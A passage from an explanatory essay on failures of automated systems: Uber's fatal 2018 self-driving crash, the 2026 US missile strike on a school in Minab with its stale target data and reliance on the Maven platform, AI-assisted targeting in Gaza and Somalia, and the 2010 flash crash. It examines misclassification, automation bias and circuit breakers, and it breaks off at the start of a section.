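On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As with the Tornado in 2003, a computer had detected something real but mislabelled it. But Uber's software kept changing the label, and each time it discarded its record of how the woman had been moving. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

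### How the car predicted movement

Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects in that class and from the object's *tracking history*, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. It planned the car's steering and speed to keep clear of the predicted paths.

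The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

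### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit. The woman was crossing from the left and about 350 feet ahead when the radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
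| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
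| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

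### From a wrong label to a wrong plan

The sensors worked, and the system reported no faults during the trip. The first error was that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. NTSB investigators describe classification as a challenging task for any automated driving system.

The wrong labels led to wrong predictions. Just after each change of label, the software had no history of her movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept a label for a moment, as it did 3.9 seconds before impact, it combined only a fraction of a second of movement with the goal it assumed for a vehicle, and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. In both cases the car's own lane appeared clear, so the software had no reason to plan to brake.

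At 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. That plan became impossible 0.3 seconds later. By then, the car had travelled about 280 feet in the 4.4 seconds since it first detected her.

Prediction and planning worked as Uber had designed them to, given the labels they received, but under that design a labelling mistake also erased the object's movement history. Keeping that history might have helped even with the wrong label, because several seconds of sideways movement would have been strong evidence that the "vehicle" was not following its lane.

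The software also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber knew that people did this. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Their crash record gave little warning of the flaw, since another vehicle had struck the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents.

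### The one-second wait

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then began *action suppression*, a one-second period in which it held back braking while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over.

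Uber said it had introduced the wait because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable because real emergencies are rare, as enemy missiles were over Iraq in 2003. But a built-in wait is only safe when there is time to spare, and this one used up five-sixths of the time that remained. The software also did not alert the operator when the wait began.

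After the wait, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the woman got no benefit from the hard braking that was still possible.

Uber also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. Braking took 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, longer than the 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would have reached the point of impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. It would have been going about 22 mph if braking could have built up four times as fast. Removing the wait would therefore have slowed the car much more if Uber had also let braking build up faster.

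### The missing backups

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched these off whenever its own system was driving. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have handled 20 variations of the woman's movement. Emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but physical tests by Thatcham Research in the UK supported their results. On a closed course, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle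 or slowed significantly before hitting it.

That left the safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

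The agency said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed. It also noted that the pedestrian, who had methamphetamine in her blood, was crossing outside a crosswalk. People tend to stop watching automation that rarely fails, and Uber had weakened its safeguards against this. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars, although such checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy. An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman's life, but the software would still have had the flaw.

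### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a crash, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people. A camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

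Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with newer software. The software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber was testing its software on a crash it had already studied closely, and the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but this was at speeds of up to 25 mph, so it doesn't settle whether the wait had been necessary at 45 mph.

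### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a July 2026 study by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the sample there was small.

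Waymo reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Its earlier data, up to December 2025, shows five crashes with pedestrian injuries, compared with 66 expected from the human benchmark. These are the company's own comparisons, but they use crash reports that it has to file with the federal regulator, and outsiders can check them.

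*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the types of crash driverless cars have, using reports from every operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of the total than they do for human drivers. Waymo accounts for most of the driverless crashes in the sample, so the results are weaker evidence about its competitors.

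Cars with a good average record can still fail in unusual situations. In some of Waymo's recent failures, as in Tempe, the car detected a hazard but responded badly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that might detect a flooded lane on faster roads and slow down but not stop. Two months later Waymo issued another recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars had driven past ramp closure signs.

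The problem continued after that recall. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, state officials said that three had driven into restricted construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car controlling traffic. Days later Waymo recalled all of its driverless vehicles, a total of 4,488 according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall covered driving in closed freeway lanes, and the other covered failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, but it was still developing a remedy.

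An earlier repair may also have failed. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, although none had caused a collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the new software had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

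These failures don't invalidate the lower crash rates, which come from tens of millions of miles of ordinary driving. But Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, so its figures don't measure how safely the cars handle a closed freeway lane. Because the cars share software, one fault can also lead the whole fleet to misread a barrier, as a single human driver might, until the company repairs the fault or someone takes the cars off the road. Waymo's first construction-zone recall came more than four months before California's ban.

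## The strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The US military had about nine years before the strike to correct its record of the building, whereas Uber's software had less than six seconds to correct its picture of the woman in Tempe. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars puts the total at no more than 168, while Iranian state media have reported as many as 182 deaths.

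The Pentagon has investigated the strike but does not appear to have published the findings by early December. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received them in April. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

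The publicly visible facts are well established. Satellite images show a school, a verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. President Trump has nevertheless said that he does not think the US was responsible. What happened inside the military's systems is much less certain, because nearly all the information comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

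### A record that went out of date

The school building used to belong to the base, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard runs. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Workers also removed the watchtowers near the building, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Torpey (2026), *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, this work was finished by 2017. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

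US databases still listed the site as military. The entry was probably correct originally, so the first error in the chain was the failure to update it. Such errors are hard to notice because nothing happens when they occur. The Tornado's transponder, by contrast, failed during a flight, when a test could have revealed the fault.

One analyst did notice changes at the site and logged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

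Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target. Those reviews may have done harm, since a later reader would naturally trust an entry that colleagues had recently confirmed.

The Decoder also cites a report that the military relied on seven-year-old images. If so, the images dated from about 2019, and a commercial satellite picture from 2018 already showed playground markings and a football pitch. Old images were therefore only part of the problem, because someone also had to look at them and check what the building was.

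### From the database to the launch

The Defense Intelligence Agency sent Central Command data with a code that labelled the building a military target, and officers there used the data to produce the coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old targeting data against newer satellite images. The New York Times reported in March that investigators did not yet know who had failed to do this.

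Further checks should have followed the target's selection. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual practice, based on interviews with former military officials. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list, and people look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see something odd, they can have software compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but a reviewer who sees only a recent picture of a building with a military label has little reason to be suspicious.

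There is also an optional procedure, target vetting, that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether Central Command used it.

CNN reported in July that commanders had received warnings about outdated intelligence. The fullest version of the report is in Chinese, in the news agency Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets as the war approached, so analysts began with "high-tier" ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat. Many "low-tier" targets still had old information when the war began, and for some, including the Minab site, it was about ten years old. Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings to update the Iranian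 entries before using them. Senior commanders went ahead without updating them, and two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency".

According to Torpey, staff then entered the site and other candidates into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the US software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It can rank targets, propose weapons for each and identify the unit best placed to strike. It had included Claude, Anthropic's language model, since late 2024. Torpey says Maven recommended the Minab site as a target for the first day.

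By then the target code, the list and the recommendation all appeared to confirm that the building was military. But all three came from the same database entry, so their errors were dependent, like the two signs of a missile that the Tornado's dead transponder produced. Maven's ranking added information about how useful a strike would be, but not about whether the target was real.

### A thousand targets in a day

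US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for extra confirmation.

Striking more targets leads to more mistakes even if the quality of the records stays the same. Suppose 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong in a way that would endanger civilians. A list of 50 targets would probably contain one such mistake or none. A list of 1,000 would contain about ten, and 13,000 strikes based on similar records would include about 130. To strike 20 times as many targets without increasing the expected number of mistakes, planners would need records with one-twentieth the error rate.

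Checking the records would have been feasible. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare one site's record with a recent image and a public map, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or a day's work for about 63 people. The Defense Intelligence Agency and its sister agency for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the commands. A thorough check might take far longer than half an hour, but the list had been in preparation for years.

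Unlike a Patriot crew facing a missile, the United States could choose when to decide on the school, because the building was fixed and it chose the day the war began. Commanders had a reason to strike many targets at once, since forces that survive the first day can scatter or shoot back. But that reason applies mainly to launchers and aircraft, and much less to a low-tier site that nobody had checked. Leaving such sites for the second week would have allowed some time to check them, with only a modest military disadvantage.

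### The people who might have checked

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out, according to Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). Torpey reports that these teams have since shrunk by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. A Central Command spokesman denied that its team had only one person but gave no other figure, TribLIVE reports. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

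Wes Bryant, a former branch chief in the office that was updating the no-strike lists, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped that work. The lists name protected places such as schools and hospitals.

These specialists would have asked who was inside the building, not just whether it was worth striking, so their review would have been more independent than another look by the planners. But the entry was already wrong when the teams were at full strength, and Bryant said it was well known at that time that the no-strike list was out of date. The cuts removed one of the better chances to catch the mistake, though the teams might still have missed it.

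### The dispute over AI's part

Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why. The officials named this overreliance as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated satellite images.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven.

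Months earlier, in March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The former officials who had spoken to Albergotti blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos. They said AI would probably have done better, since an internet search could have revealed the school. They also said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas analysts would have selected the Minab base in advance.

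A strike from long before language models offers some support for this view, because it followed the same pattern of a wrong record and misplaced trust. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

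The two sides largely answer different questions. Albergotti's sources explain where the false label came from, and there is strong evidence that human record-keeping was at fault. Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody removed the label later. Reliance on Maven could have contributed to that even if the software worked as Palantir designed it. That would be automation bias, since people who believe a system checks for stale data will check less themselves, whether or not it does. But nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many of Maven's users believed it made such checks, or whether any of them handled the Minab file.

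If officers had put the school on the first day's list by hand, without Maven, the missile would still have hit it. But they would have prepared fewer targets in the time they had, and a low-tier site might have waited long enough for somebody to look at it. Maven's speed therefore seems more likely to have contributed to the strike than any mistake in its output, although this is an inference and the Pentagon's report could show that it is wrong.

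*El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, published by Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), repeats the widely quoted claim that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figure comes from 2024 data on recognising objects in images and does not measure the error rate of target lists in Iran. The Minab mistake was also of a different kind, because a system that recognised every object perfectly would still have found a building at those coordinates, as the database led everyone to expect.

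### Warnings and new checks

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that should disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. There are no published figures for how many they catch, how many they miss or how often they raise a false alarm. Palantir also has a commercial interest in civilian protection, which it was making part of its sales pitch by November, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

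Whether such features would have saved the school depends on which account of the failure is right. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform already contained alerts about old intelligence. If commanders saw those alerts and overrode them, they might have overridden another from Maven too. Bloomberg reported that some users waited for a warning that never came, and a new flag could have changed what they did. Both accounts could be true of different people. The warnings may have stayed in the databases when staff moved the entries into Maven, or reached senior officers but not the people using the software.

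A warning is also less useful when it applies to most of a list. If hundreds of Iranian entries needed an update, the alert on the school's entry gave nobody a reason to check it first. It would have been more useful to flag the few sites where something contradicted the label. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Google's data do not come from the military's database, so this check would not repeat that database's errors. It would very probably have worked in Minab, although it would produce some false alarms, such as when a real base has a clinic on its grounds, and would miss places that no public map shows.

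A stricter rule would have kept any entry above a certain age off the strike list until an analyst had renewed it. This kind of rule, called a *circuit breaker*, halts a process when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. A hurried commander could not have overridden it by ignoring a message, but the strike list would have been shorter on the first day.

Nothing stopped this chain before the missile hit, and the military was slow to use what it learned afterwards. Some personnel knew within hours that the US had hit the school. Cohen's sources say Central Command restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. The Pentagon also did not order the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the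 separate investigation was meant to replace it. That may justify skipping the assessment, but it doesn't explain the delay in using what the military had learned. Any other outdated entry in the database could have led to another wrong strike in the meantime.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

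### Reviews in Gaza, a Chinese ship and strikes in Somalia

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, that software called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. Officers also said they knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. That check can catch a woman mistaken for a male suspect, but it will miss nearly every man wrongly marked as a militant.

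The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. The officers' anonymous testimony is hard to reconcile with this description, though officers can rush through an independent examination that the rules require. No comparable figure exists for Minab. Even several minutes of review there would have failed if the reviewers had looked only at the coordinates and the military label, so where reviewers get their information matters at least as much as how long they spend on it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions.

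Torpey reports another case, which became public that same month. A US special operations analyst used a chatbot, which produced the false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces came close to boarding the ship. Asking for the underlying report should quickly expose an invented claim like this, because no such report exists, whereas the stale entry in Minab had a real origin and a long history that made it look trustworthy to anyone who traced it. An invented claim becomes harder to catch once an analyst copies it into an intelligence summary, because readers then take it for a colleague's judgement.

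There is little evidence on whether AI targeting raises or lowers civilian harm over many strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study published in November, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Civilian harm increased after that, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against the promise that AI makes strikes more precise, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes used the software. The US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and then carried out more of them, which could have increased civilian harm even without AI.

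Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid in Syria against the leader of Islamic State, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people made the fatal mistake afterward, when they decided what it was doing there.

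## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, dropped by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down. Most of the trading programs involved did what their owners had set them up to do, but the way they reacted to one another caused the damage. By contrast, the Patriot batteries, the Uber car and the planners of the Minab strike each misidentified a particular object.

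The crash began in the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. Each E-mini contract was worth about $55,000. Investors who own shares and fear a fall can sell E-minis as a *hedge*, because a profit on the futures would offset part of the loss on the shares. *Liquidity* is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price much, and it depends on how many others are ready to take the other side. In *high-frequency trading*, a firm's computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and hold very little for long. Such firms do a large share of E-mini trading, but none had a duty to keep trading when prices fell.

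Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They released their joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The account below comes mainly from the summary of those findings in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

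### An order to sell 75,000 contracts

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm in New York, the Dow had fallen about 2.5%, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but according to MarketWatch, many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

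The company could have relied more on human judgement by asking a broker to arrange a large private trade or by entering the orders by hand. For an earlier sale of similar size or larger, it had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used a program set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the order was filled. The program finished in about 20 minutes.

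That choice is the closest thing to a first error in this chain. The rule makes sense in a calm market, where a seller who accounts for less than a tenth of the trading is unlikely to overwhelm the buyers. But it uses volume as a measure of how many people want to buy, and on 6 May volume rose while buyers were disappearing.

### How selling raised volume and volume raised selling

High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers of the program's contracts. Together they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they would normally hold, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce it. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Few longer-term investors were buying, so the high-frequency traders began to trade largely with one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000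 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holding.

The selling program sold faster when trading volume rose, and every change of hands counted as volume. Contracts the program had already sold could therefore increase its next sales when traders resold them, even though no buyer had kept them for long.

A simplified calculation shows how strong such a feedback loop can be. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute. In the next minute the program sells 9% of that, or 900. If each of those contracts changes hands six times within the minute, counting the program's own sale, total volume rises by 5,400 to 15,400. In the following minute the program sells 9% of that, or 1,386, and volume rises to about 18,300.

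More generally, let B be the volume of other trading per minute and m the number of times each contract changes hands. Each minute's volume is B plus 0.09m times the previous minute's volume. If 0.09m is less than 1, volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09m). With B at 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute once it settles | Program's sales per minute |
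|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 3 | 13,700 | 1,230 |
| 6 | 21,700 | 1,960 |
| 9 | 52,600 | 4,740 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Keep growing |

Once m passes about 11, each contract sold leads to more than one further sale, so the loop does not settle and only the size of the order limits the selling.

This account is simplified. The fast firms also traded contracts from other sellers among themselves, and they would have traded heavily even without the program. But the program's changing pace fits the pattern. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes up to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes after that, or nearly 6,700 a minute. If it kept to its 9% target, trading volume must have risen from roughly 30,000 contracts a minute to 75,000.

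A rule that took account of price could have made the loop correct itself, because a falling price would have slowed the sales. The company's earlier mix of methods did take account of price.

### The five-second pause

By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. At its average pace up to then, the selling program alone would have used them up in under 25 seconds. The price had dropped 1.7% in the previous 15 seconds.

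The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains this safeguard. Many investors leave *stop orders*, which turn into orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. One such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. The software halted the market if a cascade of stop orders was about to push the price outside a set range (for the E-mini, six index points either way, or about 0.6%). During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

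The first price after the pause was three ticks (0.75 index points) higher than the last price before it. In the next three minutes, the price rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, according to a speech by CME Group, the exchange's owner.

The halt lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program, though too short for most people to make a considered decision. More importantly, it applied to both buyers and sellers, so new buy orders could accumulate before anyone could sell into them. The regulators concluded that such a pause can give people time to reconsider and let programs reset. One event can't show how far the price would have fallen without the halt, and buyers might have returned anyway. Still, the fall had been getting faster until trading stopped, and it did not resume afterwards.

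The selling program continued until about 2:51, and the market absorbed more of its contracts while prices were recovering than while they were falling. The size of the order alone therefore cannot explain the crash, because the order did its damage when the market was running out of buyers.

About 13 and a half minutes passed between the program's first sale and the exchange's halt, so a person at the fund company could have switched the program off. A price limit would not have needed anyone to watch. If the company had set the program to stop after a 2% fall, it would have stopped by 2:44 at the latest, before the fast firms began rapidly reselling contracts to one another.

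### From futures to individual shares

Arbitrageurs make money from small price differences between markets. When the E-mini became cheap compared with the shares in the index, they bought E-minis and sold the shares, or sold SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This usually keeps prices consistent. On 6 May it spread the selling from the E-mini market into the stock market, and SPY fell more than 6% in about four and a half minutes. In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the CFTC, called this connection between markets a major lesson of the day.

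Many individual shares kept falling after the pause in futures, even though the E-mini had begun to recover. Firms that normally offer to buy and sell these shares had begun to withdraw. Their trading systems paused automatically when prices moved past a set threshold, so that staff could assess the situation and decide whether to resume trading. Staff had sensible reasons for caution. The firm might be close to its loss limits, its systems might not cope with the volume, and prices were falling in so many markets at once that some people feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms switched to manual trading, but they could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

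Late or unreliable price data made it harder for firms to decide whether to keep trading. A trading firm combines data from many exchanges, and if one feed lags behind another, the firm may be unable to tell a real fall from an error, which gives it good reason to stop trading. The regulators did not think that delays were the primary cause of the crash, but they found that uncertainty about the data affected what people did.

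Firms also worried that the exchanges would cancel some trades and leave others in place. Suppose a share has been trading at $40. A firm buys 1,000 shares at $12 and sells them at $30 as the price recovers, expecting a profit of $18,000. If the exchange cancels the purchase because $12 was absurdly low but lets the sale stand, the firm owes 1,000 shares that it doesn't have. Buying them back at $40 leaves it with a loss of $10,000 instead. This risk was greatest for firms that bought at the lowest prices, when buyers were most needed.

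Each firm's pause acted as a circuit breaker, protecting it from trading on information it did not understand. But the pause also removed the firm's buy orders while others' sell orders kept arriving. With fewer buyers, the next sale pushed the price down further, which could trigger another firm's pause. The futures exchange's halt avoided this problem because it stopped sellers too.

The same fall in prices led many firms to pause trading at once, so they could not fill in for one another. None of the pauses had malfunctioned, and a firm could reasonably assume that others would still be trading when it stopped.

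Meanwhile, more sell orders were reaching the exchanges. Brokers' partner firms, which usually fill small investors' orders themselves, began sending them there instead. Falling prices also triggered small investors' stop orders, many of which were orders to sell "at the market", or at the best price available.

Market makers, firms that had to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times, could meet this duty with a *stub quote*, a price so extreme that they did not expect anyone to accept it. Once the serious orders had gone, the exchanges' computers matched customers' orders with the stub quotes without checking whether the prices made sense. Some people sold shares for one cent each, and others bought shares for $100,000 each.

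Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. They were a tiny part of the market, since over 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded in that period changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. Most share prices were back to normal by about 3:00. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel the 20,000 trades, so much of the worst harm was reversible, unlike the harm in Tempe or Minab. But the cancellation didn't cover smaller price moves, so an investor whose stop order had sold shares at 55% below their 2:40 price kept the loss.

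The existing market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger that day. The SEC and the exchanges soon added halts for individual shares.

### Was one order to blame?

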